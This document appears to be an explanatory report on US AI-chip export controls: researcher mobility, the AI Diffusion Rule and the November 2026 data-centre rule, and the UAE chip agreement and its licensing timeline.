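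Singaporean employers don't have that exemption, which may give American companies an advantage in recruiting. An engineer who wants to work with the latest hardware could join an American company's office across town instead of waiting for a local employer to get a licence. Something similar could happen in Israel, where the new rule makes it harder for local chip designers to get their chips from factories abroad, but not for American companies with Israeli offices. In both places, the limits could lead researchers to change employers without leaving the country.

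Offices that test new chips or handle data that must stay in the country still need local hardware. Offices in China need a licence to import it, even if they are American-owned.

Opening an office abroad doesn't avoid the rules on know-how either. If a Chinese engineer joins a chip team in Zurich, showing the engineer controlled US technology can count as a deemed re-export to China. The AI chip exemption covers this case too, and BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* describes further exclusions for staff abroad. The gate-all-around requirement generally still applies in Switzerland. If the engineer worked in Beijing, sharing the technology would be an ordinary export to China, so the exemption for deemed exports would not apply.

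### Have Chinese researchers left the United States?

If chip limits cause a shortage in China, ambitious researchers might move to the United States, where they can run larger experiments. But the limits might also encourage Chinese researchers to stay at home, where the government and companies are paying for a domestic chip industry and for AI that depends less on Nvidia.

The most useful study of departures is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). It started with a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and followed the 100 who had taken their first degree in China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

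Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term. The result of 87 out of 100 in this sample is not statistically distinguishable from that rate. Sheehan and Zhuang contrast this stability with a sharp rise in departures of Chinese-origin researchers across many disciplines. Better access to chips may be one reason AI researchers were more likely to stay, but high salaries and the concentration of AI companies in the United States would also encourage them to stay.

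The ten who left were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, one of the founders, Yang Zhilin, returned to China in 2023 to start Moonshot. China had just lost legal access to the best chips, and his company needed thousands of them. His case proves little about other researchers, but it shows that chip limits don't deter everyone.

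Headcounts also omit some of what a country loses when scientists leave. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute worries most about losing tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. But Lee suspects that a drop in arrivals may eventually matter more than the departures.

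### Are fewer researchers coming from China?

The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough measure of origin. The table combines figures from Sheehan and Zhuang with one from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which reports that 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The last row is calculated from these shares.

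| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Came from China | 29% | nearly half |
| Worked at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Came from China and worked in the US | about 16% | about 16% |

The number of Chinese researchers grew much faster than the number who went to the United States. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution came from China, the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from about 38% to well over half. That assumption seems reasonable, since the Paulson Institute's own figure for 2019 was 37%. Chinese researchers in the United States made up about the same share of all authors in both years, so most of the change came from growth in China.

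The chip limits cannot have caused this change, because authors submitted their NeurIPS papers in May 2022, five months before BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips. The controls may have strengthened the trend later, but showing that would require a comparable sample from recent years. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University was the most common author affiliation on papers accepted in 2025, ahead of Google. The ranking shows that Chinese universities stayed strong under the limits, but it doesn't measure how many of their researchers would otherwise have gone abroad.

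China's efforts to bring scientists home are much older than the chip limits. The recruitment programmes started in 2006, and the best-known one, the Thousand Talents Program, began in 2008, according to *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, an article from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. The study behind the article tracked returning scientists through more than 600,000 papers from 2003 to 2022. It covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences, where AI chips were rarely a reason to choose one country over another, so it can't measure the effect of chip limits on AI researchers. But it shows that scientists were returning for other reasons well before 2022.

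### Have the limits reduced joint research?

Chip rules don't forbid American and Chinese researchers from writing papers together. A Chinese group that is short of compute may have more reason to look for an American partner who can run the experiments. The limits could still discourage joint work if universities feared breaking the rules or if each side saw the other as a security risk.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of publication records, found that the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors fell between 2020 and 2024. It links the fall to less collaboration between China and the United States, which it attributes to technological competition and strained relations. The study doesn't separate the effect of chip limits from that of the rest of the competition.

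It also cites earlier figures from Stanford University's AI Index. The number of joint AI publications by Chinese and American researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the smallest annual increase since 2010. Joint work had therefore almost stopped growing before the October 2022 controls. The pandemic probably contributed, since it kept researchers from meeting in person.

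Collaboration held up better in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Since 2017, when China overtook Britain, American safety researchers have co-authored papers with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* But most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, and China could remain first even if the total number of joint papers fell.

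Other American restrictions can do damage that might be mistaken for an effect of the chip limits, as a dispute at NeurIPS in March 2026 shows. The conference announced that it would reject papers from any institution under US sanctions, saying it had to comply with the law. China's largest federation of technology professionals called for a boycott. NeurIPS then reversed the policy and apologised, as Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters.

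The reversal came within four days, but the dispute continued. Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn funding for scientists who planned to attend, and some Chinese researchers refused to help oversee the conference's paper reviews (The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026)). A later fall in joint papers could partly reflect this episode, which had nothing to do with AI chips.

### Does immigration policy matter more?

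When the AI Diffusion Rule appeared, the Gradient Flow newsletter's *Navigating Washington’s New Frontier on AI Controls* suggested that tighter controls might push talented researchers away from the United States, but that the right immigration policy could attract them. Some people argue that visas matter far more than chips.

The timing supports them. Sheehan and Zhuang trace the recent pressure on Chinese researchers to visa restrictions that began in 2018, followed by prosecutions, many of which collapsed, and then pandemic travel bans. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. All of this came before the chip controls, which Sheehan and Zhuang don't name as a reason for leaving. They also mention the growing appeal of China's AI industry, which neither visas nor chip limits fully explain.

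Immigration rules also affect more people, because a visa can be refused to a researcher in any field, while a deemed-export licence matters only to those who need certain technology. According to ICAS, a Washington research institute that studies US-China relations, the Trump administration has since cut university research budgets, increased scrutiny of Chinese students' visas and introduced a $100,000 application fee for the H-1B work visa. The fee is a serious expense for a university group, enough to rent an H100 for nearly six years at $2 an hour, but a minor one for a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on compute.

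The evidence on immigration policy is not conclusive either. ICAS cites a survey in which Chinese students who had experienced discrimination on campus were 4.6 times as likely to plan to return to China. But the survey measured plans rather than actual moves, and campus discrimination is different from a visa rule. Most of the AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample also stayed despite seven years of worsening relations. Visas and the wider political climate probably have more influence on students deciding where to go than on settled professors and engineers.

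Chip limits might matter more for the small number of researchers who want to train the largest models, since few places have enough compute for that work. If so, the limits would make American laboratories more attractive, which would partly offset the effect of strict visa rules. A researcher in Malaysia or Brazil who needs less compute can usually rent chips remotely, so has less reason to emigrate over the new licence requirements. There is no good measure of how many people in either group have moved because of compute.

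## What did the general rules require, and of whom?

The United States has written two general rules on AI chip exports since 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export AI chips to any country, with exemptions that depended on where the buyer was, where its parent company had its headquarters and how many chips it wanted. The November 2026 rule requires licences for far fewer countries, but it restricts who may use AI chips in foreign data centres.

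### The AI Diffusion Rule's country groups

BIS's rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided the world into three groups. The favoured group was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests, though the second criterion is hard to measure.

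Companies in the favoured group generally needed no licence, but they had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. Once a buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS.

The exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated. A Swiss company's data centre in Germany would not have qualified, because Switzerland was outside the favoured group.

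The rule left the existing restrictions, including the presumption that BIS would deny a licence, in place for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The remaining countries, roughly 150, made up the middle tier.

### How could a middle-tier buyer get chips?

Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit, and the seller had to send this certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to report any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

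This allowance did not cover chips sold through a distributor, which could have been an obstacle for universities that buy servers from a local reseller. They would have had to buy directly from the exporter or wait for a licence, even for a single server.

For larger orders, the seller had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until its licences for a country reached a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, across 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. Each application had to include a purchase order or a similar contract, which could be conditional on approval. A licence would normally expire after a year. BIS would have counted chips against the cap as it licensed them, so a buyer that applied late might have found the cap already used up.

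The general rule allowed for country agreements from the start. A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100% if it gave the US government suitable assurances about protecting the chips. A company that wanted more than the cap allowed was supposed to name the foreign officials whom US negotiators should contact.

The largest buyers could apply to become national validated end users. An approved company had its own limit in each country, which rose over time:

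| Period | Limit per company and country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,583 | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS set the limits for approved companies about 12 months behind the compute it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. These companies' chips did not count towards the national cap, and several companies could qualify in the same country. By 2027, three approved companies could have had 960,000 H100-equivalents between them in a country with a cap of 50,000. How much compute a country could import therefore depended mainly on how many companies there could pass BIS's review.

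BIS called that review intensive. Applicants had to disclose their dealings with government and military organisations in embargoed countries, and officials from several departments would examine each application. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. This process is much easier for a large cloud company with a legal department than for a new company trying to build its first big data centre.

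### Limits on the largest cloud companies

Companies from the favoured group could apply to become universal validated end users. This single authorisation would have let a company such as Microsoft build data centres in any country outside Macau and the embargoed group. In return, the company would have had to keep most of its AI chips in the favoured group.

Suppose an American cloud company owns 1 million H100-equivalents. The rule would have limited it as follows:

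| Location | Maximum share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All countries except the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| All countries outside the favoured group | 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the favoured group | 7% | 70,000 |

The company would have had to spread its 250,000 chips over at least four middle-tier countries, since three could hold only 210,000. A British or Japanese company with the same status would have faced the 25% and 7% limits but would not have had to keep half its chips in the United States.

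Because the limits were percentages, a company could expand abroad only if it also expanded at home. If this company had 60,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and wanted 80,000, it would have needed about 1.14 million in total, which meant adding about 123,000 elsewhere. It would also have had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data centre.

### Why the rule also covered finished models

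A country without enough chips to train a powerful model could still use one if it obtained the model's weights. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. BIS would presume that licence applications for most recipients outside the favoured group should be denied. The rule exempted models with published weights and closed models less capable than the best published one.

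The threshold of 10^26 calculations gives an idea of how strict the chip limits were. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed in a long training run, one chip would need about 2.9 million days to reach it. A buyer with 1,700 H100s, the small-order allowance for one year, would need almost five years. All 50,000 chips in a country's cap, working together, would need about two months.

A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a model above the threshold if it put its whole quota in one place. BIS expected the frontier to have advanced by then, because leading developers were making their training runs several times larger each year.

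### The case for one worldwide rule

BIS argued mainly that a worldwide licence requirement would make diversion harder. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in various uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. If BIS requires licences only where it has already found diversion, smugglers can move to another country. A worldwide requirement leaves them fewer places to go, and it lets the US government see where large numbers of chips are.

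Later events give this argument some support. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries needed licences for AI chips before November 2026, when BIS added five more because of the risk of diversion. If chips were being diverted through those five countries, an earlier worldwide requirement might have caught some of them. Information on buyers would also have been useful in Malaysia, whose trade minister admitted officials did not know who was importing Nvidia's AI chips.

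But the AI Diffusion Rule also had gaps. Ten front companies that lied on their certificates could together have bought 17,000 H100s a year under the small-order allowance. BIS could have looked for suspicious patterns in the certificates, but only after the chips had shipped. A dishonest buyer located and headquartered in the favoured group of countries needed no licence.

The second argument was that the rule was predictable. Buyers and governments could look up their limits for the next three years, and companies had four months before they had to comply. When BIS announced the rule, it listed greater clarity for foreign partners and industry among the benefits. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that the rule streamlined licensing for large and small orders.

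The benefit to small buyers depended on their country. A university in a middle-tier country where buyers already needed licences, such as the United Arab Emirates, would have gained an allowance. A Swiss university, which had needed no licence, would have gained nothing and would have had to fill in a certificate.

The rule was also less predictable after 2027, because BIS gave no quota figures for later years and planned to review the quotas every year with three other departments. Some Swiss researchers were already planning five years ahead.

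### The case against it

Foreign governments and American technology companies objected strongly. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD expected the restrictions to push some countries towards Chinese suppliers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI.

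All three companies stood to lose sales. Their prediction was also doubtful in the short term, since Huawei could not make enough AI chips even for Chinese customers. Smith's point about trust is more convincing, because a government choosing a supplier for the next decade may care more about whether Washington could later cut its quota than whether the quota is large enough now.

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier objected that EU countries worked closely with the United States on security and should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. The rule would have split the EU's single market between two tiers. A worldwide rule with country groups can still treat close partners differently from one another, which gives those in the lower group a reason to negotiate.

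The rule's complexity was another problem. To find out whether it needed a licence, a seller had to know where the customer was located, where the customer's parent company was headquartered, the total processing performance of the order, and everything the customer had already received that year from other sellers. The seller could not check what others had supplied, so it had to rely on the customer's certificate. The exemptions reduced the number of licences, but each had its own conditions.

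### BIS's paperwork estimates

When a US agency asks companies for information, it has to estimate how long they will spend providing it. BIS expected the AI Diffusion Rule to lead to 800 more submissions. It estimated that a licence application would take 29.6 minutes and that a submission under a licence exception would take an average of 1.5 hours.

BIS did not divide the 800 submissions between the two types. They would take about 395 hours if all were applications and 1,200 hours if all were for exceptions. At $38 an hour, the rate used for such work in a later BIS rule on the United Arab Emirates, that time would cost between $15,000 and $46,000.

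These figures greatly understate the rule's full burden because they cover only time spent on paperwork. They leave out legal advice, investigations of customers, security improvements at data centres, the work of BIS's own staff and the time applicants spend waiting. If 800 applications each took 38 days, the 2023 average, the combined wait would be about 83 years, compared with 16 days of filling in forms.

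The Emirates rule shows another weakness in this way of measuring burden. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) made several licence exceptions available for many kinds of goods. BIS predicted about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which would save companies 25 hours and $950.

BIS also expected companies to spend more time on exceptions, but it did not estimate how much. By its averages, documenting the use of an exception takes three times as long as completing an application. If each of the 50 applications were replaced by one use of an exception, paperwork would rise from 25 hours to 75. The burden measured in hours would be heavier, but companies might still welcome the change because they could ship without waiting for a decision.

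### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In place of broad licensing, it issued guidance to help exporters recognise signs of diversion and comply with the older controls, according to *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025). This moved some of the work from licensing officers to companies, which had to decide whether a customer looked suspicious.

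The regulations still required a licence for AI chips going anywhere in the world, but BIS enforced this only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. A company that shipped 10,000 H100s to a Swiss buyer without a licence would have followed BIS's announced policy but broken the rule as written.

A company could also have made the opposite mistake of assuming that BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule let it sell to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. In guidance published on 31 May 2026, more than a year after its original announcement, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences in such cases. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that this licence requirement predated the rule, so the promise did not cover it.

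BIS's criticism of the rule grew harsher over the same period. In its annual report for the 2025 fiscal year, BIS (2026) called the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have suffocated the world's AI industry. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's own estimate of 800 extra submissions, but neither is a serious measurement, because the estimate left out most of the costs and the annual report was promoting the new administration's record.

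Replacing the rule took much longer than dropping it. The Commerce Department withdrew one draft in March 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*) and published the final replacement eight months later. According to BIS (2026), which now has to administer the rule, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

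### What does the November 2026 rule require of data centres?

Under the main new control, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that AI chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country.

The threshold applies to the computing power these customers receive, not to the size of the data centre. Suppose a Norwegian data centre has 20,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. That is about 9.5 million TPP, so the centre can keep buying chips without a licence. If it rents the company 800, or 12.7 million TPP, its suppliers need a licence for any further AI chips sent there, including those meant for Norwegian customers.

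The operator must also get permission if it moves from 600 to 800 chips after the rule took effect, even if it bought the chips long before and never dealt with the original exporter. It cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the customer's work between two connected sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for customers from embargoed countries separate from the rest.

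The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, if a data centre's customer is a Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese one, its computing power would count towards the threshold. An exporter may therefore need to know who its customer's customers are and whom they work for.

BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how the data centre screens its customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. If an exporter is refused this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows about a forbidden use, according to the law firms Holland & Knight and WilmerHale. The National Law Review instead describes the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Either way, an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. It must also tell the recipient that switching to a restricted use later will need BIS's permission.

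A data centre may exceed the threshold when serving Chinese companies if it only runs systems that recommend or rank products and content, and if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Under this exemption, a Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s abroad to choose which products to show its customers. It would lose the exemption if it also used them to write product descriptions, because systems that generate new content don't qualify.

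### How strict is the 12 million TPP threshold?

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the older figure limited how many chips one buyer could receive in a year, while the new one limits how much computing power a data centre can provide to certain foreign companies.

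The certificate that buyers in the favoured group had to sign is a closer comparison. It would have stopped a French cloud company from renting out enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need nearly 11 years to train such a model. The new rule is therefore much stricter about Chinese customers, but it doesn't limit what the French company can rent to Swiss or Polish customers, whom the certificate would also have covered.

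### Existing contracts and legal doubts

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to companies from embargoed countries have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale note that the rule does not define "significant" here, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. The rule also does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

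The threat is strongest against an operator that plans to expand, since it needs new chips from American suppliers. An operator that has all the chips it wants may be more willing to take the risk.

An older rule requires a licence for chips exported "for" a company from an embargoed country. BIS now maintains that this always included cases in which such a company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, a supplier may have broken the law if it sent 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian data centre in 2025 for a Chinese company that was going to rent 600 of them. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier projects contestable.

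A more basic doubt is whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access. The agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS seemed to think it needed a change in the law. The requirement for new shipments looks easier to defend than the requirement for permission to keep providing a service with chips already abroad, because sending chips abroad is an export in the ordinary sense.

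### Which countries need licences now?

The second part of the rule depends on the destination. BIS restored the written licence requirements for the groups of countries where it had been enforcing them and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In these five countries, companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

That exemption does not apply to the control on data centres. An American cloud company can bring 10,000 H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence. But if it rents more than 750 of them to Chinese companies, it needs a licence, as a Malaysian operator would.

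Law firms disagree about whether the new licence requirement covered the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight list it alongside the five countries, while WilmerHale and A&O Shearman name only the five. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register largely settles the question. It states that BIS would continue to require licences for AI chips going to the Emirates, except for government agencies and companies on an approved list, so the requirement was already in force in November.

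The disagreement probably comes from a change in how the regulations are organised. Until July, the Emirates belonged to a group of countries that needed licences for AI chips. BIS then moved it to a more favourable group, which would normally have ended the requirement, but kept the requirement by relying partly on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide provision. When BIS removed that provision in November, it had to name the Emirates separately to keep the requirement, which made an existing requirement look new.

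BIS can extend the rule without issuing a new one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, and BIS can tell individual companies they need a licence for particular customers or destinations. The Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA.

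### The two rules compared

The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the national caps, the small-order allowance, the control on model weights and validated end user status for data centres. Morrison Foerster note that it kept both an exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store AI chips and the provision that extends US authority to foreign-made AI chips worldwide.

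| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | All countries, in three groups | About 45 countries by destination; all foreign countries for data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries |
| Who must apply | Sellers, for orders above the allowance; large buyers that want approved status | Sellers to the listed countries; sellers and operators, if a data centre exceeds 12 million TPP |
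| Who or what is exempt | Companies from the favoured group; small orders; approved buyers; chip manufacturing | Companies with US headquarters in the five added countries; approved buyers in the Emirates; recommendation systems, from the data centre control; chip manufacturing |
| National cap | 790 million TPP for middle-tier countries through 2027 | None |
| Finished models | Licence for the most powerful closed models | None |

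Which rule is less burdensome depends on the buyer. The next table applies both rules to five orders. Only the buyer in the last order has customers from embargoed countries.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss university buying 100 H100s from the exporter | No licence, but a certificate | No licence |
| Swiss cloud company buying 10,000 H100s | Licence under the national cap, or approved status | No licence, but a check of how it screens customers |
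| Malaysian cloud company buying 10,000 H100s | Licence under the national cap, or approved status | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| American cloud company buying 10,000 H100s for Malaysia | Licence with a presumption of approval, or approved status | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Norwegian data centre buying H100s while renting 1,000 to a Chinese company | Probably no licence | Licence |

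The Swiss cloud company benefits most from the change, and the Norwegian data centre loses most. The comparison is less clear for the Malaysian company, because the old rule guaranteed approval until the country reached its cap, while the new one has no cap but does not guarantee approval. A company that wanted a few thousand chips early in 2025 would probably have preferred the old rule, and one planning a very large data centre might prefer the new one.

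The two rules also give the work to different people. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have kept a running total for each country and reviewed the largest buyers in advance. Under the November rule, BIS has no quotas to track, but exporters have to investigate how data centres screen their customers, and data centre operators have to monitor how those customers use the chips. If an exporter checks a data centre and decides it needs no licence, it has only its own records to rely on if BIS later disagrees, whereas a licence application has a set form and ends in an official decision.

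## How do country-by-country agreements work in practice?

A country agreement sets out what two governments intend to do, but it rarely allows a company to ship anything. The best-documented examples are the arrangements the United States announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. In both cases, the first licences came months later, and the first chips came after that.

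### What does an agreement contain?

The table shows the main terms of the Emirati agreement and what the two governments left for later. G42 is the UAE's leading AI company. Its chairman is the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan.

| Subject | Terms announced or reported in May 2025 | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Reportedly up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year | The number in each licence |
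| Recipients | American cloud companies and approved providers, with a fifth of the chips reportedly for G42 | Approval of each company |
| Security | Closer alignment with US rules, customer checks and protection against diversion | Detailed security and reporting conditions |
| Investment | US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates | Specific projects and their timing |

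The security and investment terms come from two announcements, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) and the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Neither gives a number of chips. The figure of 500,000 chips comes from a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), which cites two anonymous sources who described a draft that might run until 2030.

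That figure does fit the plans for a new 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that each gigawatt needs roughly 500,000 chips, so filling the campus would take about 2.5 million chips, or five years' supply at the reported rate.

Accounts of the investment condition differ. The White House compares the size and power of data centres in the two countries. Bloomberg reported that the Emirates would match the value of the chips it received, dollar for dollar (The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025)). Tom's Hardware describes a broader condition, under which the buyer's country matches all its domestic spending on AI infrastructure.

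The difference could be worth billions of dollars. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* puts the cost of 500 megawatts (MW) of AMD chips and related equipment at about $10 billion, so a gigawatt would cost about $20 billion. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) describes Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a $30 billion site. The Emirates might therefore have to invest either $20 billion or $30 billion in the United States for the same data centre. Some of that money might have come anyway, because the country had already promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years.

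An agreement like this doesn't change the export regulations, so a seller still needs a licence unless BIS amends those regulations. Licences let US officials hold back chips until the other government keeps its promises. According to The Star, BIS issued Nvidia's first licences only after the Emirates had made concrete investment plans, and the timing of later ones would depend partly on how those plans progressed. Some US officials thought the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions, which BIS could add to each licence.

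### The Emirates under the Biden administration

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023, out of concern that the chips might reach China. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The Biden administration "largely orchestrated" the deal, according to a New York Times report quoted in Nover's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*.

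The two companies also signed a binding agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, on how they would protect the technology. It covers physical security, cybersecurity, technology transfer and customer checks (Microsoft, 2025).

The chips followed slowly. The United States approved a sale of Nvidia chips to G42 in 2024, according to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024). Officials did not approve the chips for the Microsoft partnership until December because they were still worried about China (Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024)). Under Biden-era licences, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, or roughly 6,800 H100s, as the A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's peak speed.

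A wider agreement between the governments achieved less. The US and Emirati presidents met in Washington in September 2024 and agreed to cooperate on AI, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The agreement did not secure a lasting supply of chips. Four months later, the AI Diffusion Rule put the Emirates in the middle tier, with a national cap that a further agreement could at most have doubled.

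### How long did the Emirati chips take to arrive?

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Older rules still required licences for AI chip exports to the Emirates.

| Date | Step | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft receives the first licences | About 4 months |
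| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves chips for G42 | 6 months |
| 8 May 2026 | The Emirati ambassador announces a first delivery | Nearly 12 months |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS lets G42 and other named recipients buy without licences | Nearly 14 months |

American companies were the first to get licences to ship chips to the Emirates. Microsoft's licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg reported in October that Nvidia had received its first licences for the Emirates under Trump. None of those chips were for G42, and some Emirati officials were frustrated by the slow pace.

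The US Commerce Department has authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip. It announced the approval on 19 November (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approval is conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

This was 7% of the volume reported for a single year, but 35,000 GB300s are still equivalent to roughly 88,000 H100s, because each performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. That is well above the AI Diffusion Rule's cap for the whole country, but a little below its limit for a single approved company at the end of 2025. G42 might have done about as well under that rule, without a special agreement, if it could have passed BIS's review, but its past ties to Huawei make it doubtful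 that it would have passed.

The first announced delivery came almost six months after G42's approval. The UAE ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, did not say how many chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Microsoft had its licences much earlier and may have received chips sooner.

G42 had to meet the security conditions during those months. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the approval depended on G42's system of safeguards for American chips, which the company calls a Regulated Technology Environment. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system so US officials could check whether anyone was using its chips in breach of export rules. Two months later the State Department described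 G42 and its partners as still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

The governments' joint working group, with officials from several US departments, first met on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement (Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*).

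War caused some of the delay. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and the war disrupted ports and supplies. But the war can't explain why G42 waited six months for its first approval in 2025. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes that wait to slow licensing and disputes within the US government.

### Did the July 2026 rule end licensing for the Emirates?

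The July 2026 rule ended licensing only for recipients that BIS had approved. The rule in the Federal Register lists Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or organisations that receive government grants. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), criticises press reports that the change abolished licences.

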